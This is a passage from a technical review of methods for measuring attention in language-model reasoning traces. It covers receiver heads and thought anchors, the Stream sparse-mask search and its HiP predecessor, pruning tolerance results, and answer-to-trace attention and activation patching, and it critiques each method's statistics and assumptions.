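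The next step averages each column of the sentence matrix, which shows how much attention one sentence receives from the text after it. The result is the vertical attention score, named after the vertical stripe that a much-attended sentence makes in a picture of the matrix. With *N* sentences in the trace,

$$v^h_b = \frac{1}{N-b-3}\sum_{a=b+4}^{N} M^h_{ab}$$

The sum starts four sentences after *b* because tokens attend strongly to the text just before them, and this local attention would otherwise outweigh attention between distant sentences. In a trace of 144 sentences, the rule removes only 426 of the 10,296 pairs. Scores near the end of a trace are less reliable because they average over fewer later sentences. In this trace, the first sentence's score averages over 140 later sentences, the fifth-from-last sentence's score uses only one, and the last four sentences have no score.

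The paper describes this gap in two ways. According to the main text, the average covers pairs at least four sentences apart. According to an appendix, the calculation omits the four entries immediately below the diagonal, which would leave only pairs at least five apart. The two versions differ by only 140 pairs in a trace of average length, but those pairs are among the closest included in the average, so anyone repeating the analysis should try both.

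Each head now has a list of *n* scores, one per sentence. To find out whether a few sentences stand far above the others, Bogdan and colleagues compute the kurtosis of the list:

$$\kappa_h = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (v^h_b - \bar v^h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (v^h_b - \bar v^h)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar v^h$ is the head's mean score. The fourth power gives great weight to outliers. If one sentence in ten scores 0.0020 and the other nine score 0.0002, the kurtosis is 8.1. With two such sentences in ten it falls to 3.3, and with five it is 1, the lowest possible value. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. (Some software subtracts 3 from every result, which doesn't change the ranking of the heads.)

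Kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a sink in the question, the scores of all the sentences in the trace shrink, but their kurtosis can stay just as high. A sink inside the trace is a bigger problem because the sentence containing it becomes an outlier, which can give the head a high kurtosis regardless of what the sentence says.

Finally, the kurtosis of each head is averaged over the twenty traces, and the heads at the top of the ranking count as receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is its mean vertical attention score over the top *k* heads:

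$$R_b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h \in \text{top } k} v^h_b$$

This last average uses the original scores, so a head that gives little attention to the trace contributes little to *R*, even if its kurtosis is high.

### Do the same heads stand out every time?

Head 6 in layer 36 is the paper's main example of a receiver head. Its vertical attention scores are low for most of a trace and peak sharply at a few sentences, while most of the other 39 heads in the layer have flatter curves. Across the model, most heads have fairly low kurtosis and a minority have much higher kurtosis. No natural boundary separates receiver heads from the rest, so the term refers to the heads that rank highest in kurtosis.

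To check whether the ranking of heads depends on the choice of problems, Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems and found a correlation of *r* = .67 across heads. Each half contains only five problems, so a ranking based on all ten should be more stable. Its reliability is estimated at about .80 using the Spearman-Brown formula, the standard correction for this difference.

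That is a good correlation for a sample of ten problems, but it covers all 1,920 heads and does not show how many of the top 16 would stay there with new problems. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between layers. Kurtosis rises towards the later layers of this model, so two halves of the data would agree to some extent even if the order of heads within each layer were random. All ten problems are mathematical, so the same heads might not stand out in a trace about law or programming.

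The other test measures whether receiver heads concentrate on the same sentences. For each trace, Bogdan and colleagues correlated the vertical attention scores of every pair among the top 16 heads. The mean correlation was *r* = .60, compared with .45 for randomly selected heads. The receiver heads agree more, but three quarters of their agreement is also present in heads with no special role. Some of this shared pattern probably comes from sentence position, which affects every head's scores. The relevant result is the difference of .15, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

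### Which sentences receive the attention

To find out what the highly attended sentences have in common, Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, sort all the sentences into eight categories:

| Category | Function | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Algebra, arithmetic and other manipulations | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling facts, formulas or details of the problem | 20.1% |
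| Plan generation | Deciding or stating what to do next | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Expressing doubt, re-evaluating, backtracking | 14.0% |
| Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the problem | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | Stating the answer | 0.7% |
| Result consolidation and self checking | Summing up intermediate results; verifying earlier steps | about 14.6% together |

The boundaries between categories are not always clear. In one trace, GPT-4o labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management and "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self checking. To test the labels, Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict them from the reasoning model's last-layer activations. Its macro-F1 score, which weights every category equally, was 0.71 out of a possible 1. The categories evidently correspond to differences in how the model represents the sentences,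 although the classifier could also be relying on typical wording such as "wait".

Plan generation, uncertainty management and self checking received the most attention from the top 16 heads, and active computation received very little. The same three categories scored highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. The differences were less visible, but each of the three scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and active computation in tests that compared the categories within each trace (*p* ≤ .01 in all six comparisons).

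Bogdan and colleagues take this as a sign that high-level sentences organise a trace and calculations fill in the details. Averaging may explain part of the difference. A remark like "Let me check that" has only a few tokens, while a line of arithmetic can have dozens, partly because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If most of the attention to a sentence goes to one token, such as the full stop, the shorter sentence has the higher mean.

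In one trace from the study, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. It then converts the number to 419,430 in decimal and works out that this needs 19 bits. It notices the contradiction, repeats both calculations and eventually explains the difference by a leading zero. The sentences with high receiver-head scores include numbers 20 (which announces the conversion), 34 (which introduces the formula for counting bits), 42 (which recalls the earlier answer of 20), 46 (where the model decides to recheck its work) and 59 (where it accepts the result).

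These sentences divide the trace into sections a reader would recognise, and such an outline would be valuable for a trace of a thousand sentences. But the example is a single trace, and interpreting it relies on reading the text alongside the scores. The outline can also miss an important step. Sentence 13, in which the model first considers converting the number to decimal, had the largest effect on the answer when Bogdan and colleagues regenerated the trace, but they do not name it among the sentences that receive high attention.

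### Comparing reasoning models with base models

If receiver heads support long reasoning, training a model to reason might strengthen them. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by feeding the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to its base model, which was not trained on reasoning traces. They identified the receiver heads again, sorted the sentences by their score in each model, and compared sentences of equal rank. The highest-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, and low-ranked sentences received less.

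Using the same text for both models rules out differences in trace length and wording. However, the reasoning model wrote that text and the base model did not, which could account for some of the gap. A second comparison on text written by the base model would help measure this effect. Because the comparison goes by rank, the top-ranked sentences may also differ between the two models. The 1.8 compares how unevenly the two models distribute their attention, and does not mean that any particular sentence became 1.8 times as prominent.

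The same test found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous" for this reason in an appendix, but in the introduction they present stronger narrowing as a general feature of reasoning models. The effect appeared in one model and not the other, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim.

### Choices that affect the scores

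The number of heads that count as receiver heads varies from one analysis to another:

| Analysis | Heads used | Share of the model's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between heads, sentence categories and base-model comparison, Qwen-14B | 16 | 0.8% |
| The trace about binary digits, Qwen-14B | 32 | 1.7% |
| Comparison with regenerated traces, Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| Sentence categories, Llama-8B | 64 | 6.3% |

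Bogdan and colleagues explain that using 64 heads for Llama-8B gave more pronounced differences between the categories. Reassuringly, they report that the highest-scoring categories stayed the same. They evidently tried more than one number of heads and reported the one with the clearer result, so the size of the differences depends on a choice made after seeing the data. If the six significance tests used those 64 heads, their *p*-values are somewhat too low.

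An analyst can avoid this problem by saving the vertical attention scores of all 1,920 heads and repeating the analysis for 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 heads, which takes seconds once the scores are saved. The scores take up about 1 MB for an average trace in the study and less than 9 MB for a trace of 32,768 tokens with sentences of the same length. It is also better to select the heads on one set of traces and score the sentences on another, because heads selected for their peaks in a particular trace will have peaks there.

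The four-sentence gap also needs care with other models, because their sentences may differ in length. At 29 tokens per sentence, the gap excludes about 116 tokens. For QwQ-32B, whose sentences averaged 130 tokens in *TRACE*, it would exclude about 520. Measuring the gap in tokens would make the two models easier to compare.

Sentence position is a more serious difficulty, and Bogdan and colleagues devote an appendix to it. As a trace grows, each new token divides its attention among more earlier sentences. This lowers the scores of late sentences, because early ones also receive attention from tokens that have few other sentences to attend to. But tokens also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of late sentences because all the text that follows them is close by. In a trace of 120 sentences, a sentence with 19 others after it is at most 19 sentences away from the later sentences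 that attend to it, while an early one can be 99 away.

Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, and acknowledge that skipping nearby pairs removes only part of the proximity effect. They considered weighting the matrix by position but decided against it because exploratory analyses gave no sign that position invalidated their findings. The appendix includes no numbers from those analyses. Position matters when comparing categories because self-checking sentences tend to occur in the second half of a trace and problem setup at about the one-tenth mark. Comparing each sentence only with others at a similar position would show how much of the difference between categories remains. A later section examines how strongly position and trace length distort the scores.

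### Receiver heads in other models

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making reasoning traces harder to use for training rival models, applies the method to traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It identifies thought anchors by the attention sentences receive through receiver heads, treats high-scoring sentences as influential, and classifies their function in a separate step. Treating these scores as a measure of influence goes further than the original evidence, since Bogdan and colleagues found only a modest correlation between receiver-head scores and the effects of regenerating a trace.

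The blog post *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. It uses 100 responses to grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The post counts a head as a receiver head if its mean kurtosis exceeds the 99th percentile for its model, which gives 12 of 1,152 heads in Qwen and 3 of 272 in Gemma. As the post notes, these counts cannot show which model has more receiver heads, because the threshold selects about 1% of heads in either model.

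The location of the heads is more informative. In Qwen, kurtosis rises sharply in the second half of the network, while Gemma's few receiver heads are mostly in early layers. The post suggests that reasoning models may need to gather information from particular sentences shortly before producing output. But the two models also have different developers, architectures and training data, and their responses were not matched for length. Any of these factors could explain the pattern. Testing the effect of reasoning training would require comparing two versions of one model on the same text, as Bogdan and colleagues did.

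The location of receiver heads is uncertain even within a single model. A project on legal reasoning, described in the LessWrong post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found them concentrated in the later layers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and called this consistent with the original findings. But Bogdan and colleagues observed a rise towards later layers only in Qwen-14B, not in this Llama model on mathematics. The discrepancy may be due to the kind of text, or the two groups may have judged the pattern differently. Recomputing attention only for the later layers would save time on a long trace, but it is safer to check all layers first on a few shorter traces of the same kind.

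## Keeping only the strongest links: Stream

Averaging over sentences still requires computing every attention weight once, which takes about 930 times as many operations at a million tokens as at 32,768. Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to skip most of this computation. For each short stretch of text, Stream searches for the few earlier stretches that receive the strongest attention, and it ignores the rest. It produces a sparse mask that records which query-key pairs were kept, and an analyst can read this mask as a map of the strongest links.

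### How the search works

Stream cuts the queries into blocks of *b*<sub>q</sub> tokens and the keys into blocks of *b*<sub>k</sub> tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest 32 tokens for something close to a sentence and 128 for a paragraph. (A later section deals with blocks that cut across sentences.) A third setting, *k*, is the number of key blocks that each query block may keep. For one query block in one head, the search has five steps:

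1. Divide the keys into *k* equal branches.
2. Cut each branch in half, which gives 2*k* branches.
3. Score each branch by the first key block in it that the query block is allowed to attend to. The score is the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in that key block.
4. Keep the *k* branches with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each remaining branch is a single block.

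Suppose that a query block can attend to eight key blocks and that *k* is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each block holds one token, and the scores are already scaled, so they are ordinary attention logits:

| Key block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The two initial branches are blocks 1–4 and 5–8. Halving them gives 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, whose first blocks have logits 9, 3, 5 and 1. Stream keeps 1–2 and 5–6. The next halving leaves blocks 1, 2, 5 and 6, with logits 9, 2, 5 and 6, so the search ends with blocks 1 and 6. It misses block 4, which has the highest logit, because Stream dropped the branch 3–4 after scoring only block 3. Stream never scored block 8 either.

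In a softmax over all eight blocks, block 4 receives 65% of the attention, and blocks 1 and 6, the two that the mask keeps, together receive 25%. A softmax over only the kept blocks would give block 1 a weight of 95%. An analyst can avoid this distortion by computing the kept weights with the log-sum-exp from the fused kernel. The sum of those weights, here 0.25, is the share of attention that the mask covers.

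The right value of *k* is usually unknown at the start, so Rosser and colleagues test different values. They run the model with the masks applied, so each head can use only the links it has kept, and check whether the model still generates the same two tokens in a row as it did with full attention. A binary search finds the smallest *k* that passes.

The published pseudocode for Stream has two indexing errors that implementers need to fix. It numbers the branches from 1 but calculates their starting positions with a formula meant for numbering from 0, which would skip the first 1/*k* of the text. It also rounds the midpoint of a branch down, so a branch of two blocks never splits and its second block can never enter the mask.

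### What the stated costs assume

Rosser and colleagues give the costs as O(*T* log *T*) time and O(*T*) memory. Each of the *T*/*b*<sub>q</sub> query blocks scores 2*k* key blocks per round, and each score takes *b*<sub>q</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> dot products. With about log₂(*T*/*b*<sub>k</sub>) rounds, one head needs at most

$$\frac{T}{b_q}\cdot 2k \cdot b_q b_k \cdot \log_2\frac{T}{b_k} = 2\,k\,b_k\,T\log_2\frac{T}{b_k}$$

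dot products. The mask itself consists of *k* block numbers for each query block, or *kT*/*b*<sub>q</sub> numbers in all.

The memory and time estimates both assume that *k* stays the same as the trace grows. If *k* grows in proportion to *T*, so that the mask always removes the same percentage of links, both memory and time grow quadratically again. A large *k* is also a problem during the search for *k*. A trace of 10,000 tokens has about 313 blocks of 32, so an ordinary binary search begins by trying *k* at around 156, where the mask saves almost no memory or time. Starting at 1 and doubling until the model passes would keep memory and time low in most of the trials.

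Following the pseudocode literally would also make memory use quadratic, because it takes the causal mask as a full *T* × *T* input. At 100,000 tokens and one byte per entry, the mask would occupy 10 GB. To keep memory use linear, a program has to use the token positions to determine which pairs are allowed.

Rosser and colleagues report that one pass with Stream takes less time than two ordinary forward passes, and they describe their code as unoptimised. At 10,000 tokens, however, the search for *k* needs about eight Stream passes. Exact recomputation block by block needs only one forward pass plus the analysis, so it is probably faster at that length. Stream should be faster on much longer texts, especially if the analyst fixes *k* in advance.

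### The method Stream builds on

*A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of search, called HiP, to make existing language models faster on long inputs. HiP computes attention only over the keys it selects and discards the selection once the output is ready. Stream uses nearly the same algorithm but keeps the selection, because interpretability researchers want to see it.

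HiP relies on what Lee and colleagues call attention locality, the tendency of neighbouring keys to have similar logits for the same query. If this holds, one key can represent its whole branch. It did not hold in the worked example, where block 3 had a logit of 3 and block 4 had a logit of 10.

Lee and colleagues prove that the best key is more likely to be in whichever of two neighbouring branches has the centre token with the higher logit. The proof covers a search for a single key (*k* = 1) and assumes that the difference between two logits is normally distributed, with a spread that increases with the distance between the keys. They tested this assumption on three models and found that it fitted well, except in a few heads in early layers.

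The guarantee does not carry over to Stream, because the proof relies on scoring each branch by its centre and Stream uses the first block instead. A key at the end of the left half is next to the first block of the right half but far from the first block of its own half. If neighbouring keys have similar logits, the search will tend to follow the wrong half.

A second weakness appears near the end of the search. Lee and colleagues found that HiP's choices in the last few rounds are almost random, because the remaining branches are so close together that their logits hardly differ. When they kept all the tokens within a range of 16 or 32 around each selected position, performance on a set of long-text tasks rose from 92% to about 98% of full attention's, but processing a 128,000-token prompt took 1.7 to 2.1 times as long. Stream with 32-token blocks stops at about this range, so it should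 avoid the worst of those rounds.

Lee's team leaves the first few layers of the model unpruned. Rosser and colleagues explain that attention in these layers is much less concentrated, and that pruning it can severely damage the model's output. The recommended number of unpruned layers is three. An analyst who follows this advice gets no mask for those layers and has to examine them some other way.

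### Stream on reasoning traces

For their reasoning experiment, Rosser and colleagues followed the design of *Thought Anchors* but used a smaller model from the same family, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They picked ten problems in the same way, from a set of 500. They split the traces into 32-token chunks instead of sentences, then used GPT-4o to sort the chunks into the same eight categories.

At 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream discarded 97 to 99% of the links, and the model still produced the same next two tokens. The masks still showed the peaks in the vertical attention scores, which point to possible thought anchors.

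However, Rosser and colleagues found the receiver heads from the full attention patterns, by averaging them over 32-by-32 blocks and picking heads with high kurtosis. They used Stream only afterwards, to generate masks for those heads. The results therefore show that Stream can reproduce peaks in heads that a full calculation has already identified. On a trace too long for the full calculation, the analyst would also have to identify the heads from the masks, and the experiment did not test whether this works.

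Rosser and colleagues report that the masks take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the dense patterns. Most of this reduction comes from storing one number per block instead of one per pair of tokens. Each block of 32 by 32 tokens covers 1,024 pairs, so this alone reduces memory by a factor of 1,024. Pruning accounts for the remaining factor of about 27 to 66, which corresponds to discarding 96.3 to 98.5% of the blocks. An appendix plots total memory and running time against trace length but does not separate the effect of block size from that of pruning.

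For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at 32,768 tokens, block averages for all heads would take up only about 4 GB without pruning. Pruning at the rates above would reduce this to between 60 and 150 MB, but storage alone is not a reason to prune at this length.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a link. The paper's conclusion reports a 60,000-fold saving at 10,000 tokens. If this compares numbers of entries, the mask holds about 1,670 blocks, or between five and six per query block. That is 1.7% of the full square but 3.4% of the causal triangle, which contains all the links that exist. If the percentages are measured against the full square, some of the "pruned" links would be pairs that the causal mask had already ruled out.

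The category results, at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, agree only partly with those of Bogdan and colleagues. Chunks that set up the problem or state the final answer consistently received the strongest attention. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks at the start and to strong attention between neighbouring chunks near the end. Bogdan and colleagues had reduced the second effect by skipping nearby sentences. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking also produced peaks in the longer traces, as in the original study. Active computation dominated in the shorter traces, although it received very little attention in the original study.

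Rosser and colleagues also found that receiver heads were harder to identify in longer traces, and they report different heads at different lengths. This complicates selecting heads on short traces, where the full calculation takes little compute, and then applying Stream to those heads on a long one. The heads may behave differently in longer texts, or the ranking may be unstable because no clear gap separates receiver heads from the rest. Following a fixed set of heads over many traces of increasing length would help to distinguish these explanations.

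### Searching for a planted fact

The second experiment was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve a known fact, the needle, from a long irrelevant text. Rosser and colleagues generated the texts with the RULER benchmark and gave them to Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-following model. This time the binary search looked for the smallest *k* at which the model produced two consecutive tokens of the needle.

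At 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the model passed the needle test with 90 to 96% of the links removed, and the path from the needle to the answer stood out in the masks. This is better evidence than the reasoning experiment provides, because the model cannot guess the needle from the surrounding text, so the links it used to find the needle must have survived the pruning.

In a text of 1,000 tokens with the needle near the middle, retrieval succeeded with *k* = 6 and failed with *k* = 3. Rosser and colleagues subtracted the *k* = 3 masks from the *k* = 6 masks to find the links present only in the successful run. They drew these links as a network across the layers, with the routes from needle to answer in red. The comparison narrows down the candidates but doesn't show that any particular link was necessary, because it includes every link Stream added between the two settings. Blocking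 the links one at a time would test which ones retrieval depends on.

Retrieval became unreliable in longer texts. When Rosser and colleagues varied the text's length, the needle's position and the amount of pruning, retrieval failed above 8,000 tokens at some settings, mostly for needles near the end. They describe the amount of pruning by an "effective sparsity" *s*, with failures from *s* = 0.1 upwards, and set

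$$k = \left\lfloor 1 + \left(\frac{T}{b_q} - 1\right)s \right\rfloor$$

The Stream paper describes a larger *s* as more pruning, but in this formula a larger *s* gives a larger *k* and therefore less pruning. At 8,000 tokens and *s* = 0.1, the formula keeps 25 of 250 blocks. If *s* were the share removed, as the text implies, Stream would keep about 225. It is therefore unclear how much Stream had pruned when retrieval failed.

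Rosser and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed *k*, which prunes late queries harder. With *k* = 5 and blocks of 32 tokens, the tenth query block can attend to ten key blocks and keeps half of them. The hundredth keeps 5%, and the last one in a 10,000-token text keeps 1.6%. In a reasoning trace, the conclusion therefore loses the largest share of its links, although analysts often most want to know what the conclusion draws on. They propose letting *k* vary with position.

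*Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026), a paper on faster attention, describes a tree search that keeps enough branches at each level to cover a chosen share of the estimated attention. The search therefore keeps fewer branches when one source dominates a query's attention than when the attention is spread over many sources. It always includes the first token, because that token often acts as an attention sink.

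### What can go wrong in the search

The two-token test checks the model's output only at the end of the text. The next two tokens are often easy to predict from the last line alone. If a trace breaks off after "so the final ans", the model can continue the word using almost nothing from thousands of tokens earlier. The binary search could then settle on a very small *k* even if the mask lacks the links the model used to work out the answer. The test checks links between two sentences in the middle of the trace only through their effect on those last tokens.

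Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is a practical substitute for a fuller test. In their trials, a model that reproduced two tokens would usually reproduce the entire output at any higher *k*. But an answer to a retrieval question is much shorter than a chain of reasoning. A stricter test for a reasoning trace would compare predictions at many positions in the text, which a single pass with the masks provides. An analyst could then choose the smallest *k* at which, say, 95% of the model's top predictions stay the same.

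Even a mask that passes such a test can omit strong links, because the search scores only a small part of the text. The left half of a branch begins with the same block as the whole branch, so each round after the first scores only *k* new blocks. With *k* = 5 and 313 key blocks, the search scores at most 35 of them, or 11%, for the last query block before the final selection.

These omissions do not average out across the trace, because every query block starts from the same branches, whose boundaries depend only on the length of the text and on *k*. For all query blocks, the search easily finds a much-attended block at the start of a branch and easily misses one in the middle. It may be especially likely to miss thought anchors if they stand out from the text around them, because it assumes that neighbouring blocks are similar. An analyst can test for this by shifting the branch boundaries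 and running the search again. If a peak disappears, it depended partly on where the boundaries fell.

More careful scoring helps but does not solve the problem. *FreeSolo* (2026), another tree search for fast attention, ranks each branch by its average key plus an allowance for how much its keys vary. The paper notes that a branch with a lower score can still hold the best keys.

Another error comes from scoring 32 queries together. Stream ranks key blocks by their largest dot product with any query in the query block, then keeps the same key blocks for all 32 queries. But logits are comparable only within one query, because each query has its own softmax denominator. Suppose one query has logits of 10, 9 and 10 with three key blocks, while another has 1, 5 and 1. With *k* = 2, Stream keeps the first and third blocks because of the first query's logits, although the second query gives 96%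 of its attention to the discarded block. Subtracting each query's log-sum-exp from its dot products would make the scores comparable. The fused kernel can calculate the log-sum-exp, but this requires the full quadratic computation.

On traces of up to about 30,000 tokens, researchers can measure all these errors directly by computing the exact block sums and checking how many of the strongest blocks Stream found. This check is worth making for each new model before using Stream on texts where the exact calculation is too slow.

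### How much pruning a model can tolerate

The most extensive evidence on this question comes from research on speed. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, tested six ways of pruning attention without retraining, on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. They measured how much accuracy the models lost on nine tasks when they could use only some of the links. The tolerable amount of pruning varied widely:

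| Task | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|
| Answering one question about one document | Little loss with 95% of links removed |
| Finding several separate facts | Substantial loss with 80 to 90% removed |
| Collecting information from the whole text, or following a chain of facts | Loss with as little as 50 to 67% removed, for some methods |

A needle test with one hidden fact most resembles the first row, while a reasoning trace probably has more in common with the third. A mathematical argument often combines several earlier results, each of which depends on others. Gemma's success with 90 to 96% of the links removed is therefore weak evidence that the same pruning would preserve the structure of a long argument. However, methods that choose separate key blocks for each query block, as Stream does, did better on the chained tasks than methods that choose one set of tokens for all queries.

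Nawrot and colleagues could prune a larger share of the links in longer texts for the same loss in performance. When they kept one link in twenty, the models lost about 33% of their full-attention score at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To hold the loss at about 20%, they had to keep a tenth, a fifteenth and a twentieth of the links respectively, or roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 tokens per query. The number of tokens kept doubled while the text became four times as long. If Stream's *k* had to grow at the same rate, its memory would increase with *T*<sup>1.5</sup>, which is much slower than quadratic growth but no longer linear.

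HiP's results also show that accuracy can fall as the text gets longer if the number of kept keys stays fixed. Lee and colleagues report that with about 1,000 keys per query, Llama 3.1 8B found a hidden five-digit passkey every time at 32,000 tokens, but only 68% of the time at 64,000 and 33% at 128,000. With full attention, it found the passkey every time at all three lengths.

Stream's masks for reasoning traces are very sparse. At a trace length of 10,000 tokens, they keep five or six blocks of 32 tokens for each query, or about 170 tokens. In the SeerAttention-R experiments, Qwen3-14B matched its normal accuracy with 2,000 tokens per query, on somewhat longer traces. Qwen3-14B had to solve entire problems with pruned attention, while the model in Stream's test had to reproduce two tokens. The twelvefold difference suggests that a mask chosen by the two-token test may lack many of the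 links that the reasoning depended on.

Nawrot and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and they caution that such models may tolerate pruning differently. Their tasks also involved long inputs and short answers, whereas a reasoning model writes most of the long text itself. Their results also don't guarantee that a variable *k* would help. One method in the study, FlexPrefill, keeps links until they cover a set share of the attention, but did no better than a fixed budget. They suspect that attention sinks used up much of that share and that the method therefore dropped weaker links that carried needed information. An analyst trying a variable *k* on reasoning traces could exclude the sinks before calculating the share.

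## Keeping only the rows or totals a question needs

Stream searches every row of the matrix for the strongest links, but many questions concern only a few rows. An analyst who wants to know which parts of the reasoning a model draws on when it writes its answer needs only the rows for the answer tokens. Measuring how much attention each token receives involves every row, but the analyst has to keep only one running total per token.

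### What a few rows cost

If a 500-token answer follows a trace of 32,768 tokens, each head has 500 × 32,768 weights from the answer to the trace, or 33 MB at 2 bytes each. All 1,920 heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B need 63 GB, compared with 4.12 TB for the trace's full attention matrices. One layer's 40 heads need only 1.3 GB, so the analyst can summarise each layer on the GPU before moving on to the next. Averaging the 500 rows leaves one number per trace token in each head, or 252 MB in float32 for the whole model.

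Computing the logits for these rows takes about 8 × 10¹² operations, 1.5% of those needed for the full matrix. The model still has to process the whole trace first, because the answer's queries depend on it. An analyst who saved the key-value cache (6.4 GB at this length) when the model wrote the trace can skip this step and run only the answer tokens. In either case, the softmax must also include the question and the earlier answer tokens, or the weights on the trace will be too large.

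The rows can also come from inside the trace. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies models that count items in a long prompt by listing them one by one. It uses the row of the token just before each listed item, where the model is about to write that item. It then divides the attention on each item in the prompt by the attention on all the items together. This ratio shows which item gets the most attention in a row, but not how much of the head's total attention goes to the items. A head that gives 0.9% of its attention to the right item and 0.1% to all the others combined scores 90%.

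### Heads that attend from the answer to the trace

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*From Reasoning to Answer*, 2025) used answer rows to study three distilled R1 models (Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B). For each model, they took 100 responses to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 100 to WildBench, a set of real user requests. They divided each text into six segments: the beginning-of-text token, the question with its instructions, the marker that opens the reasoning, the trace, the closing marker and the answer. For each head, they averaged the rows of the answer tokens and added up the weights on each segment.

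Averaged over all heads, answer tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than to earlier answer tokens. The first token was still an attention sink after distillation. The two markers received very little attention, which suggests that the models use them to separate the segments rather than to store a summary of the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "reasoning-focus heads" for the ten heads with the largest share of attention on the trace. Most are in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in Qwen-1.5B. Eight of the top ten on WildBench were also in the top ten on MATH-500. The reasoning-focus heads overlapped little with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or with retrieval heads, which copy facts from a long text.

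Ranking heads by their total attention to the trace favours heads that spread their attention evenly, because the trace is usually the longest segment. With a 100-token question and a 500-token answer, a head that weights every token equally gives 49% of its attention to a trace of 300 tokens, 92% to one of 4,000 and 99% to one of 32,768. Zhang and colleagues found such heads in the early layers, for example head 22 in layer 0 of Llama-8B, and set them aside after looking at their attention patterns. On a very long trace, such heads could fill the top of the ranking. Dividing each head's share by the share an even spread would produce corrects for this.

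Zhang and colleagues plotted one reasoning-focus head per model on sample problems. In most plots, the first answer tokens attend to the start of the trace and later ones to later parts, which forms a diagonal path. The path often ends near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model begins to check its solution or try another. Some plots show parallel paths between such words, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as alternative solutions.

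The plots show that some heads follow the order of the trace, but the role of the reflection words is less certain. The paper does not report how often a path ends near a reflection word, or how often this would happen by chance in a trace with many of them. The diagonal may also appear simply because these models usually write out the solution again in their answer, so a head that attends to the matching passage would move through the trace in order.

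All these responses were fairly short, because Zhang and colleagues capped the output at 10,000 tokens and discarded unfinished responses. On the first attempt at MATH-500, 88 of Llama-8B's 500 responses did not finish, so the analysis leaves out many of the longest traces. The paper does not give an average length for the remaining responses.

A few rows from inside a trace can help to locate an error. In one example, Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression to 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but lost the −24 after writing "C is 0" in its trace. Averaged over all heads, the rows for these tokens mostly showed attention to the text just before them. But head 2 in layer 16 gave about five times the average head's weight to an earlier remark that 0*r*³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the two zeros. However, the reasoning-focus heads also attended to the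 correct −24, so the attention weights alone do not explain why the model went wrong.

### Changing the trace's activations

To test whether the answer depends on the trace, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another. They wrote pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model produced a trace and an answer for each. The researchers then gave both texts the same closing phrases and padded them to equal length. They ran the hexagon text again, but replaced the hidden state of one token in one layer with its counterpart from the pentagon text.

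The outcome measure uses *D*, the model's score for "5" as the next token minus its score for "6":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}{D_{\text{pentagon}} - D_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the preference from the pentagon text. In this example, patching the token that states the result at the end of the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5. If the model was equally confident in the two original runs, an effect of 0.5 leaves it undecided between 5 and 6, although Zhang and colleagues call this patching "highly effective in flipping the answer".

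The effect of patching the trace token faded in the later layers. At about the same depth, patching the last answer tokens began to have an effect, so the middle layers probably carry the result from the trace to the answer. The same pattern appeared across the test set, which had 59 question pairs for Llama-8B, 67 for Qwen-7B and 22 for Qwen-1.5B, with outputs of at most 3,000 tokens. The reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the same layers, but the experiment replaced whole hidden states, so it does not show that these heads carry the result. The answer evidently depends on the trace's stated conclusion, but the experiment changed only the closing phrase of the trace, so it did not test whether the answer also depends on the earlier steps.

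### Forward-moving and scattered reading

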